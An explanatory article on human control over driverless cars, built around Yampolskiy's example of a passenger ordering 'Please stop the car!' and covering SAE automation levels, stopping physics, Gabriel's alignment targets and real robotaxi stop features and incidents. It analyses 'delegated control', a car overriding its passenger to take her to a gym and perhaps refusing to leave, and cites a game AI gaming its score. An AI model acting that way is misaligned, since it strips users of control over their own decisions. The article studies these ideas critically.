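# Human control over autonomous systems, and the case of telling a driverless car to stop

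## The stop command and the terms needed to discuss it

Human control over autonomous systems, a topic in philosophy, engineering and law, concerns how far people can direct machines that act without step-by-step instructions, and who is responsible for what those machines do. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) gives an example that shows how many different things "control" can mean here. A passenger in a driverless car on a motorway says, "Please stop the car!" The example takes up only a few lines of the paper, in which Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control an AI far more capable than themselves. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) quotes the paper in *A new control problem?* and asks what control is and when it is good to have.

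The order is easy to understand, but it is harder to decide what the car should do. If it brakes hard where it is, a lorry may run into the back of it. If it waits for the hard shoulder or the next exit, the passenger may spend several minutes wondering whether the order registered. The order also leaves out the passenger's reason for giving it. A passenger who smells smoke wants to be out of the car within seconds. One who needs a toilet would be annoyed to end up on the hard shoulder, and one who has noticed that the car is heading for the wrong airport mostly wants it to turn round.

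Whether the passenger controls the car depends on what control means. The car must brake at once if control means carrying out the literal order, but doing so may be a failure of control if it means that the passenger gets what they were after. Yampolskiy sorts the possible responses into four types of control, ranging from literal obedience to the car acting on its own view of what is good for the passenger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases its definition of "loss of control" on this classification.

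A *stop command* is any order to stop that a person inside an automated vehicle gives by voice, screen or button.

### The driving task and who performs it

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. SAE, an engineers' standards body, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The committee rejected the word "autonomous" for cars, arguing that even the most advanced systems do not govern themselves but run on algorithms and otherwise obey users' commands. In the motorway case, it is unclear how they should obey. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on the ethics of AI, Wheeler accepts the word in a milder sense, in which self-driving cars and some weapons count as autonomous because people cede a significant degree of control to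 them within their field of operation.

SAE prefers the term *automated driving system* for hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, within the conditions their makers designed them for. "All of the driving" covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or when to travel. SAE follows an older division of driving into strategic effort (whether and where to go), tactical effort (when to overtake, which speed to choose) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane). The automated driving system takes over the tactical and operational work, while the people who use or dispatch the vehicle still make the strategic decisions.

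The stop command fits this division badly. A passenger who says "stop" could mean "I want to end the trip here," which is a strategic decision and so one for the user, or "brake now," which concerns the part of driving that belongs to the system. Much of the difficulty in the case comes from this ambiguity.

The conditions in the definition are called the *operational design domain*. They may concern the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed or the geographic area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A driverless taxi that will not drive outside its district is working as designed, because the district's edge is the limit of its domain.

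SAE then sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does which part of the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
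| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

For the public, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, offers the rule of thumb that if you have to pay attention, you are still driving, even while the car steers. A person at Level 2 has little use for a stop command because they have a brake pedal. The command also adds little at Level 3, where the system hands over the driving as soon as its user asks. The motorway case becomes a real problem at Levels 4 and 5, where everyone in the car is a passenger and the system may delay even a request to hand over the driving. SAE gives the example of a car in a fast, closely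 spaced convoy. The system may steer the car out of the convoy before handing over, since a human driver may not be able to cope inside it.

The levels describe how people and machine divide the driving task, not how much control people have. SAE treats the numbers as names and denies that Level 4 is "better" or more sophisticated than Level 3. A level can't be measured with a test, because the manufacturer assigns it based on what the design is meant to do. Two Level 4 vehicles can give the people inside very different powers. One might have a steering wheel and hand over the driving on request, while another might be a campus shuttle without pedals, where a passenger can only ask it to stop.

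The *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that a person or the driving system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Often the system pulls onto the shoulder, switches on the hazard lights and summons help, but SAE also counts stopping in the car's current path or driving back to the depot. What the system can manage depends on what has failed and on the road around it. Drafters of the United Nations rules on driverless cars have proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* shows. "Mitigated" is probably the more accurate word for a car stopped in a live lane, because it implies a smaller reduction in risk.

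Under SAE J3016, a Level 4 system moves to a minimal risk condition if something it needs for driving fails, if the vehicle is about to leave its domain, or if a user requests it. The last case covers the stop command, and the standard gives the example of an emergency stop lever in a vehicle that no human can drive. If someone pulled the lever, the system would either reach a minimal risk condition, for instance on an adjacent shoulder, or stop in its path. Apart from mentioning the shoulder, J3016 gives no rule for choosing between the two, and it imposes no requirements on anyone.

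### Who has some control over the car

The passenger is one of several people who can affect whether the car stops. SAE defines a passenger as a user in the vehicle who has no role in operating it, but a passenger can still ask the car to stop. A driver does at least some of the driving in real time. Developers of test vehicles often employ a safety driver to watch the automated system and step in when it goes wrong.

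In *remote assistance*, a person outside the vehicle gives the driving system information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, if the car stops for a large object in its lane, the remote assistant might look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and instruct the system to proceed. The assistant may also give the system a new goal or path, but the system still does all of the driving. In *remote driving*, by contrast, a person elsewhere brakes and steers in real time and can overrule the system. A passenger who reaches a remote assistant is therefore talking to someone who can advise the system but cannot brake the car directly.

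The operating company authorises each trip and its route, arranges help for vehicles in difficulty, responds to customers' requests, and deals with the police and emergency services as the party responsible for the vehicle. The manufacturer made earlier and larger decisions, including the conditions in which the car will drive and how it behaves when somebody asks it to stop. SAE gives the example of a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. It does not count the officer as a remote driver, and it treats the announcement as one more fact about the road for the system to take into account. Most people, however, would say that an officer who can redirect traffic has some control over it.

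Definitions of "user" differ. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, SAE and the Chinese national standard both include the dispatcher who sends the vehicle out. The UN framework's term covers occupants, drivers, fallback users and passengers, so it apparently excludes the dispatcher.

Lawmakers can decide whether a vehicle must have a brake pedal. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found that US federal guidance from 2018 no longer assumed that a vehicle needs human control, while many states still held that a person must retain it. Some states wrote this into law, for instance by requiring safety drivers. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that the system drives at least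 as well as a competent human, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. One of the texts, draft Regulation No. 185, will take longer. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) sets a six-month period for objections before the regulation counts as adopted, and the Secretary-General received the draft only on 28 July.

### Three uses of the word "control"

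SAE's committee avoided the word "control" almost entirely. It argued that the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and that a phrase like "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. This worry is fair, but philosophers writing about responsibility can hardly do without the word, so the remaining option is to distinguish its uses.

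Engineers use "control" to mean keeping a system close to a target through feedback. A sensor measures some quantity *y*, such as the car's speed. The controller compares it with the target *r*, acts to shrink the difference, *e* = *r* − *y*, and then repeats the cycle. Wheeler's example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. No person needs to be nearby. SAE uses "control" only in this sense, for controlling a vehicle's motion along the road and across it. By this standard, the motorway car is under control whatever it does with the order. Its speed and lane position stay near their targets whether it brakes at once or drives on for ten miles, so any complaint the passenger has is about who sets *r*.

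In ordinary speech, to control a thing is to get it to do what one wants. This sense is closer to Nyholm's subject than the one used in engineering control theory, which he sets aside to write about human beings exercising control over things. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to achieve the set of states that A desires. The stop command is ambiguous under this definition because what the passenger orders may differ from what they want. Let *W* be the set of situations in which the car has stopped, as the literal order requires, and *D* the set in which the passenger has what they wanted. A halt in the fast lane with a lorry close behind belongs to *W* but, for nearly every passenger, not to *D*. Some situations belong to *D* but not to *W*. For example, a passenger bound for the wrong airport would be content if the car turned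 round at the next junction without ever stopping. A car that reliably reaches *W* therefore gives its passenger control over something different from a car that reliably reaches *D*.

In the everyday sense, a person can control something without controlling every cause that affects it. Wheeler takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with a footballer who cannot control the wind but can allow for it and still score from a free kick. A person can also control something that governs itself, by arranging the outside factors to which it responds predictably. So a car that steers itself is not necessarily beyond the passenger's control. However, *Impossibility Results in AI* warns that this kind of control is not sufficient for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

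In the moral sense, control means having enough power over an outcome to be held responsible for it. People who call for "meaningful human control" over weapons or vehicles usually mean something like this. Suppose the motorway car obeys instantly, stops in its lane, and the lorry hits it. The feedback loops worked and the car stopped when told to. But the passenger may have had no view of the road behind and no way to choose a gentler stop, so it would be harsh to hold them responsible for the collision. Even a person whose job is to step in may lack the power to do so. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a pedestrian, the first such death. On Nyholm's reading, the safety driver seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent it.

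Deaths like that one made the question pressing because they lent support to the fear that autonomous machines would cause harm for which nobody would be held responsible. Nyholm explains that if a system runs outside anyone's direct control, it may be unclear who is responsible when somebody gets hurt. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

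## Four ways a car can respond to "Please stop the car"

Who is responsible for a crash after a stop command depends partly on how the designers built the car to respond. Yampolskiy described four possible responses in 2020 and repeated them almost word for word in a 2022 journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*.

Under *explicit control*, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway, because the system takes commands nearly literally. Under *implicit control*, the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned control*, the car uses a model of the person to work out what they probably hope will happen. In Yampolskiy's example, it infers that they need a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop. Under *delegated control*, the car doesn't wait for a command. It stops at a gym because the system has concluded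 that its passenger could benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy imagines this system as superintelligent, friendly, and better than people at judging what will keep them happy and safe. He also describes a hybrid type, in which human and machine merge into a cyborg, but he expects the human part to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out.

In 2020 Yampolskiy thought that many AI assistants, including Siri, were under explicit control. Developers now aim for something close to aligned control. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Models should go beyond interpreting their specific instructions and understand people's intentions, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should use earlier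 conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully live up to the document, as Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The aim predates the October revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

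OpenAI does not want delegated control. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one the company wants its models to pursue autonomously. A car built on these principles might guess that its passenger needs a toilet, but it would not decide to take them to the gym.

### Whether the four types form one scale

Yampolskiy's four types of control differ in how literally the system takes the words, who judges whether stopping is safe, and who takes the initiative. From explicit to implicit control, only the judgement of safety passes from the passenger to the system, which still takes "stop" literally. An aligned system also judges safety, but it interprets the order by its purpose. Under delegated control, the system also takes the initiative, and it acts on what would be good for the passenger rather than what the passenger hopes for, which is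 arguably a fourth difference.

Yampolskiy nevertheless puts the types on a single line, with explicit and delegated control at the extremes and the other two in between, trading control against safety. The line roughly shows how much the passenger leaves to the system, but some ordinary designs don't fit on it. Automatic emergency braking acts without an order, as a delegated system does, but it makes no judgment about what is good for the passenger beyond avoiding a crash. Another car might infer the purpose of the order, as an aligned system does, and realize that the passenger needs a toilet. But it could then let the passenger choose between stopping on the shoulder and continuing to the rest stop.

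It is also unclear which end of the spectrum gives the passenger the most control, since getting the car to stop is not always the same as getting what one wanted. An aligned car is better at doing what the passenger wants, but only when it guesses correctly, and an explicit car is much easier to predict.

Delegated control may not be human control at all, and Yampolskiy seems to agree. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the argument in Daily Philosophy, ends its description of delegated control with "This AI is in control", and the 2022 article adds that delegated control provides no control at all. Listing it among the types of control over an AI is therefore odd.

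The word "delegated" suggests something milder. A manager who delegates a decision chooses to do so, and can set limits or take the decision back. If the passenger had told the car to stop at the gym whenever she had spent all day at her desk, a later stop there would carry out her standing order, and she would still have a good deal of control. Yampolskiy's passenger never gave such an order. If she says, "No, drive me home," and the car leaves the gym, she has a veto and therefore some control. If it stays parked, the trip is closer to kidnapping, even if the stop is meant for her benefit. Yampolskiy does not say which would happen, although a system that "knows better" sounds like one that would stay parked.

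### Braking at once and braking gently

An abrupt stop on the motorway can cause a crash, as the stopping distances and times show. At 120 km/h a car covers *v* = 33.3 metres per second. If it brakes at a constant rate *a*, it stops after *v*²/2*a* metres and *v*/*a* seconds. If the rate is 8 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road and 2 m/s² for a gentle one, the emergency stop takes about 69 metres and 4 seconds, and the gentle stop about 278 metres and 17 seconds.

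If a second car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it travels 50 metres before the driver brakes. In that time the front car slows by 12 m/s and the gap shrinks from 30 metres to 21. Even if the second car then brakes just as hard, it remains 12 m/s faster than the front car and closes the remaining 21 metres in under two seconds. The cars collide a little over three seconds after the first one began to brake, at a relative speed of about 43 km/h.

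More generally, let *g* be the gap, *t* the following driver's reaction time and *b* the rate at which that driver brakes. The following car can avoid a collision only if

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *g* + *v*²/2*a*.

The left side is the distance the following car needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has. If both cars brake equally hard, the condition reduces to *g* ≥ *vt*, a gap of at least 50 metres. With a 30-metre gap, the driver behind would have to brake at about 11 m/s² to avoid hitting a car making the emergency stop, and ordinary tyres don't usually have enough grip for that. If the car ahead makes the gentle stop instead, braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough.

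The gentle stop therefore protects the people behind, but it takes the passenger about 13 seconds and 210 metres more. These figures assume a free shoulder alongside. If the next safe place is two kilometres away, the passenger waits about a minute. Yampolskiy's "first safe opportunity" puts no upper limit on the wait, so a car could drive through a long tunnel or miles of roadworks without stopping and still count as being under implicit control. On an empty road, however, the emergency stop endangers nobody outside the car.

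### The same order in five situations

The best response depends on why the passenger gives the order. In the table, the fire, the heart attack and the child's order all happen on a motorway with a free shoulder, ten kilometres from the next rest stop, which is five minutes away at 120 km/h. The other two cases happen in a town.

| Situation | Explicit | Implicit | Aligned | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
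| Fire in the cabin | Fast, but people climb out into traffic | Good if the shoulder is close | Good if the system detects the fire, disastrous if it guesses "toilet" | Good if the system detects the fire |
| Heart attack | Stops in the lane, far from help | Stops on the shoulder, far from help | Gets help if the system recognises the illness | The same, and needs no order |
| Small child gives the order | Hands the child an emergency brake | Stops safely, for no good reason | Depends on whose wishes count | Suitable, unless the child has noticed a real danger |
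| Attacker waiting ahead | Stops well short | Stops close to the attacker | Fails unless the system knows about the attacker | Fails unless the system knows about the attacker |
| Car on a level crossing | Stops on the rails | Clears the rails, then stops | Clears the rails | Clears the rails |

In the fire, much depends on what the designers counted as "safe". A system that checks only the traffic might avoid a risky stop in the lane and drive to a refuge two kilometres away, keeping everyone in the smoke for another minute. Aligned control can do even worse. Suppose that nine in ten passengers who ask to stop on this road want a toilet. A system that always acts on the most likely reason would keep a passenger in a burning car for five minutes while it drove to a toilet. It needs to weigh how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

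The heart attack is probably the best case for delegated control. A passenger with chest pain may instinctively say "stop" but need a doctor. Whether to drive to a hospital or wait on the shoulder for an ambulance depends on distances that the system can probably estimate better than someone in pain. An unconscious passenger can't give an order, and explicit, implicit and aligned systems all wait for one, so each would continue to the original destination.

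Yampolskiy writes of "a human" giving the command, without specifying who. Under explicit control, a four-year-old who has dropped a toy can stop the car in fast traffic. Under aligned control, the car must also decide whether to follow the wishes of the child, who wants the toy back now, or the parent in the next seat, who wants to get home. Yampolskiy's example does not raise this question. Most people accept that an adult may act for a small child's good without being asked, so delegated control is least objectionable here. However, a system that discounted children's voices would also ignore a girl who says "stop" because her brother is choking.

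In the attacker case, a woman riding through a town at 50 km/h sees the man she is running from at the kerb 60 metres ahead and tells the car to stop. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres, 48 metres short of him. One that brakes gently towards the kerb, at 2 m/s², needs 48 metres and stops 12 metres from him. If the first free space is further along, the car takes her past him. An aligned or delegated system could do better by turning round, but only if it knew who he was, and its cameras show just a man on a pavement. The explicit car leaves her sitting still when she would rather get away, but it will obey if she tells it to turn round.

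Explicit control fails most clearly at the level crossing. A passenger startled by the warning lights says "stop" while the wheels are on the rails, and the car stops there. But if the passenger had spoken when the car was 20 metres short of the rails, braking hard would have been both the literal response and the safe one, so the car would have done the same thing under explicit and implicit control.

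Much of this depends on who has the decisive information. Only the woman knows about the attacker, while the car probably has better information about the traffic behind. Either might detect a fire first. A car could ask the passenger for the reason while it begins to brake gently, so that asking does not delay the stop. If the passenger took three seconds to answer "fire", the car would already have slowed from 120 km/h to about 98, over a distance of 91 metres. Asking would help little with a four-year-old passenger and not at all with an unconscious one.

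### What an AI should align with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) has a list similar to Yampolskiy's. It considers six standards that an AI's actions could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being and values.

Alignment with *instructions*, where the system does what it is told, roughly corresponds to explicit control. Gabriel illustrates the risk with CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. A program trained to maximise its score circled indefinitely and scored highly without finishing the race.

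With *expressed intentions*, the system does what the person means by the instruction. This covers both implicit and aligned control. Gabriel expects such a system to avoid destroying property or human life when it performs a mundane task, as an implicit car does when it does not stop in front of a lorry. He also expects it to act on implied meanings, as the aligned car does when it takes "stop" to mean "find me a toilet". Yampolskiy's list separates these two kinds of control, which is useful because a passenger can want the car to stop safely without wanting it to guess why.

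*Revealed preferences* are those that a person shows through behaviour. A system that follows them also resembles an aligned one, but it relies more on the passenger's habits than on what they say. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. A passenger who stops at the same rest stop every Friday may want the toilet, a coffee or a cigarette, and the difference matters when the café is closed. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since people's preferences may be misinformed, harmful or too vague to act on.

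*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. A passenger who has not noticed the rails under the car would, if informed, want to be driven clear of them. Informed preferences are hard to place on Yampolskiy's list. Aligned control aims at what the person probably hopes for, including their mistakes. But Yampolskiy's main illustration of delegated control is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish if it knew more and thought faster, which is also an informed preference. The difference is probably how much the person would have to change. Telling the passenger about the rails would change her mind immediately, whereas she might have to become a different person to prefer the gym to the sofa. Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that someone can be fully informed and instrumentally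 rational and still want to harm themselves or others.

Alignment with *well-being* means doing what is objectively best for the person, and Yampolskiy's gym is a fair example of it. The match is imperfect because this standard doesn't determine whether the car acts unasked. A car could wait for an order and only then choose the healthiest place to stop. Gabriel also counts both physical health and autonomy as parts of well-being. An unrequested trip to the gym may improve the passenger's health but reduce their autonomy, so it could fail to serve their well-being overall.

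Finally, *values* concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. None of Yampolskiy's four types corresponds to this. The driver 30 metres behind has a claim not to be in a crash, whatever the passenger wants, but Yampolskiy's descriptions mention only the person in the car. Only the word "safely" could cover anyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or find ways to include other people's goals and well-being.

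Yampolskiy cites Gabriel's list as evidence that every interpretation of alignment leads to unsafe and undesirable outcomes, but he omits the sixth item, which is the one Gabriel favours. A system that follows moral principles can take direction from a person within fixed limits, such as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A car built on that principle would stop when told to unless stopping endangered others, such as the people behind it. It would behave much like a car under implicit control, except that danger to the passenger alone would not delay the stop. Gabriel does not think this settles the matter, since somebody still has to decide which values to use and who may choose them.

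### From operator to commander

In *Cognitive ability-demand gap analysis with latent response models*, Hossain and Yeasin (2014) study how to measure the gap between what a task demands and what a user of assistive technology can do. Yampolskiy attributes six machine roles to them. An agent operator carries out commands, a servant carries out the intent behind them, an assistant offers help as needed, an associate suggests a course of action, a guide leads human activity, and a commander replaces the human. Yampolskiy says the same conclusions apply to all such lists.

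The operator is under explicit control. The servant, like Gabriel's expressed intentions, could be under implicit or aligned control. The commander fits delegated control well, but the guide fits it less well because a guide still has somebody to lead.

The assistant and the associate have no counterpart among Yampolskiy's four types. A car in the associate's role might take the initiative by announcing a rest stop in five minutes and asking whether to pull in, but the passenger would decide. On Yampolskiy's list, the system takes the initiative only under delegated control, where it also makes the decision. This weakens the claim that the same conclusions apply to every such list, because a car that suggests a stop takes very little control away from anyone.

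Hossain and Yeasin want systems that adapt to their users' abilities and needs, which suggests that a car need not stay in one role. During a heart attack, the passenger's ability to direct the car falls within minutes, just as the decisions become more urgent. The car may do best as an operator at the start of such a trip and as a commander near the end.

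## What driverless cars do now when a passenger tells them to stop

Saying "Please stop the car!" aloud in a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, may do nothing. Operators tell passengers to use a touchscreen, a phone app, a button or a door lever, and the microphone may not be on. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, tells passengers that it records sound only while they talk to a support agent, according to *Comparing Robotaxis* by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith. Smith rode in Waymo's cars in San Francisco and in Baidu's in Wuhan in early 2025.

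### From the request to the stop

According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, passengers who want to get out early can tap "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen, where the option is listed with the cabin preferences. The car then looks for a safe spot and stops there unless the passenger cancels the request. A support agent may call to check that everything is all right.

Smith found that this search could delay a passenger's exit by several minutes and several city blocks after the request to stop. In the motorway example, reaching a safe place two kilometres away took about a minute, so a crowded city street may be a harder place to stop than a motorway with a shoulder.

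According to another Waymo help page, a car may also stop in the road if the driving system determines that this is safest. Passengers can't request this with the "Pull over" option. A rider reports in PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* that the ride also stops if anyone climbs into the driver's seat or touches the steering wheel. Waymo forbids passengers to do either, so this is hardly a stop function, and the rider does not say how quickly or where the car stops.

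Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the passenger can touch "Pull Over" on the screen, use the app, or press a button marked STOP between the ceiling lights. All three make the car pull over as soon as it safely can, which the guide says may take longer on a highway. The STOP button also ends the ride and connects the passenger to support.

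The stronger method is to pull the door lever firmly all the way up during the ride. This releases the door mechanically, and the car then ends the trip and stops in its lane "as soon as safely possible". A light pull does not stop the car. Tesla intends the firm pull for passengers who are in imminent danger or whose car has not responded to a request to pull over. At high speed, however, the car might only pull over, and the guide does not define high speed.

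Tesla's caution is consistent with the motorway calculation, but it makes the control least predictable on a fast road, where a passenger with a fire in the cabin may wait longest for the car to reach a safe place. The guide also gives inconsistent instructions about when to use the STOP button, which a frightened passenger is unlikely to sort out during the ride. One page reserves the button for emergencies. Another lists it among the ways to end a ride when there is no immediate danger, followed by a warning not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger.

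Still, the lever gives passengers a control that Tesla once reserved for its staff. When the company launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat. Riders could call support or ask the car to pull over, but only the employee had a "Stop in Lane" control, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. Teslarati describes an employee pressing it when a car seemed to have trouble with a delivery truck that was parking in front of it.

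At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a member of staff confirms a passenger's request to stop before the vehicle pulls over. The passenger presses "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or contacts support, and the staff member speaks to them through the vehicle's audio system. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), the vehicle "will then pull over", but only when conditions indicate that it is safe. An emergency button above the seats calls Zoox's staff rather than 911, and they can have the vehicle pull over or bring in the emergency services.

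The manual's wording suggests that the confirmation comes first, which would delay the stop. The delay matters less at low speeds, and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and firefighters, limits the vehicles in San Francisco to roads with a speed limit of 25 mph. A car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed stops in about eight metres. Stopping in the lane would be much less dangerous on those roads than on a motorway, but the manual offers the passenger only a pullover.

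Baidu's Apollo Go gave its passengers the least control over stopping. In Wuhan, Smith could change the destination in the app but apparently had no other way to order an early stop, although Smith did not try asking a support agent. The cars picked people up, and seemingly dropped them off, only at fixed points. If another vehicle blocked one of those points, the car waited instead of stopping just behind it. Apollo Go now also runs in Dubai, where Dubai Taxi Company tells passengers who need help that they can phone customer service or press an emergency button that connects them to the police. Its list of ways to get help does not include a stop button.

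A car that has pulled over has reached its minimal risk condition, but the passenger may still be inside. At Zoox, support staff help open the doors after a requested pullover. If the touchscreen fails and nobody answers, the passenger can pull an emergency handle, which the manual describes only as a way to open the doors. The manual also tells passengers to stay seated if the vehicle stops unexpectedly, unless staff or an audio message directs them to leave.

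The industry has not settled how these functions should work. In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies developing driverless vehicles, published a best practice on emergency stops by passengers. AVSC (2020) says there was no consensus on how to balance the passenger's agency against the unexpected effects of a stop in moving traffic, but it recommends giving passengers some way to intervene, partly to build public trust. According to ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, the document favours an emergency stop function, a call function or both, which should be noticeably different from the controls for ordinary route changes.

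The consortium's director compared this to a lift, where passengers know they are not in control but can stop it and ask for help. The comparison fits the call button well but the stop button less well, because a stopped car, unlike a stopped lift, may have traffic coming up behind it at 120 km/h.

The word "stop" on a button can mislead passengers. In test rides by MOIA, Volkswagen's shuttle company, a red button marked "SOS/Stop" connects the passenger to the fleet control centre, which deals with the problem together with the safety driver on board. According to MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, passengers who misuse the button may lose their place in the trial. This penalty may discourage false alarms, but it may also make a passenger with a real worry hesitate to press the button.

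Tesla handles the child who wants a dropped toy more directly. It does not allow anyone under 13 in a Cybercab.

### Who else can stop or move the car

Remote staff often have more control over the car than the people inside it. The Waymo support agent whom Smith reached could direct the car to pull over but could not open its windows. Baidu's remote staff had more control, because a person in the Wuhan support centre could drive the car using controls like those in a car. That person could in principle carry out a passenger's "stop" exactly, but might not hear it in time.

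Sitting in the front seat does not guarantee control either. One Tesla robotaxi in Austin kept circling a busy car park because it could not find the exit. InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* reports that the safety monitor in the front did nothing and the passenger in the back had to call support.

A company can also stop cars by changing where its fleet may drive. In May 2026, a Waymo car halted before it reached its passenger's hotel. A support agent told the passenger, Schwartz, that a "huge blockage" was in the way and suggested requesting another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft", according to Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026). But Waymo said its operations team had put a restriction in place after learning of a planned protest. The team was restricting part of a city and may not have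 known that Schwartz was there.

Police officers and firefighters can direct traffic around a driverless car, but they may not be able to switch off its driving system. Only a remote operator or a Zoox employee at the scene can take a Zoox vehicle out of autonomous mode, according to the company's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan*. Officers have to call a phone number or talk to staff through a speaker on the door. Under the plan, they should treat anyone inside as a rider who cannot speak for the company.

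This matters most in a fire. Firefighters can reach the passengers without Zoox's help by opening the doors with an outside button or, if that fails, by breaking a window and pulling the emergency release. But they need Zoox's help to be certain that the vehicle will not drive away. The company tells them to call its remote operators, with the licence plate number ready, to make sure that autonomous mode is off.

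### When stopping is the dangerous part

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 did the most to show that pulling over can be dangerous. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. A careful person would have done roughly the same and stayed there, but the car then moved again to pull over.

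Instead it moved off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph, before it stopped for good. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The driving system had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it had lost track of the woman. It therefore tried to get out of traffic, as its designers intended after a minor collision.

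California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to make them stay stopped after a collision like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Nobody had told the Cruise car to stop, but the crash is relevant because the car pulled over, which is what most operators now offer a passenger who asks to stop. Pulling over is usually safer than standing in a lane, but the car has to move to do it, and must detect what is around and under it. Tesla's current instructions partly reflect this. *Get Support With Robotaxi* explains that a car that detects a collision is designed to stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights, but passengers are told to tap "Pull Over" if the car is still moving after a collision. If somebody were under the car, a passenger who followed this advice would be requesting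 the manoeuvre that Cruise had to remove.

Staying put can also be dangerous. During a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars stalled mid-ride and stranded their passengers (The Edge Singapore, 2026). Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the decision. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting and added to the congestion.

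For several minutes at least, the cars that waited here could not manage without their remote assistants. Smith had already asked what a Waymo does while it waits for an answer. Smith argued that if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, the system arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

On 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*. GDN Online's version of the story adds a traffic officer's estimate that the failure affected at least 100 cars. The officer also said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic.

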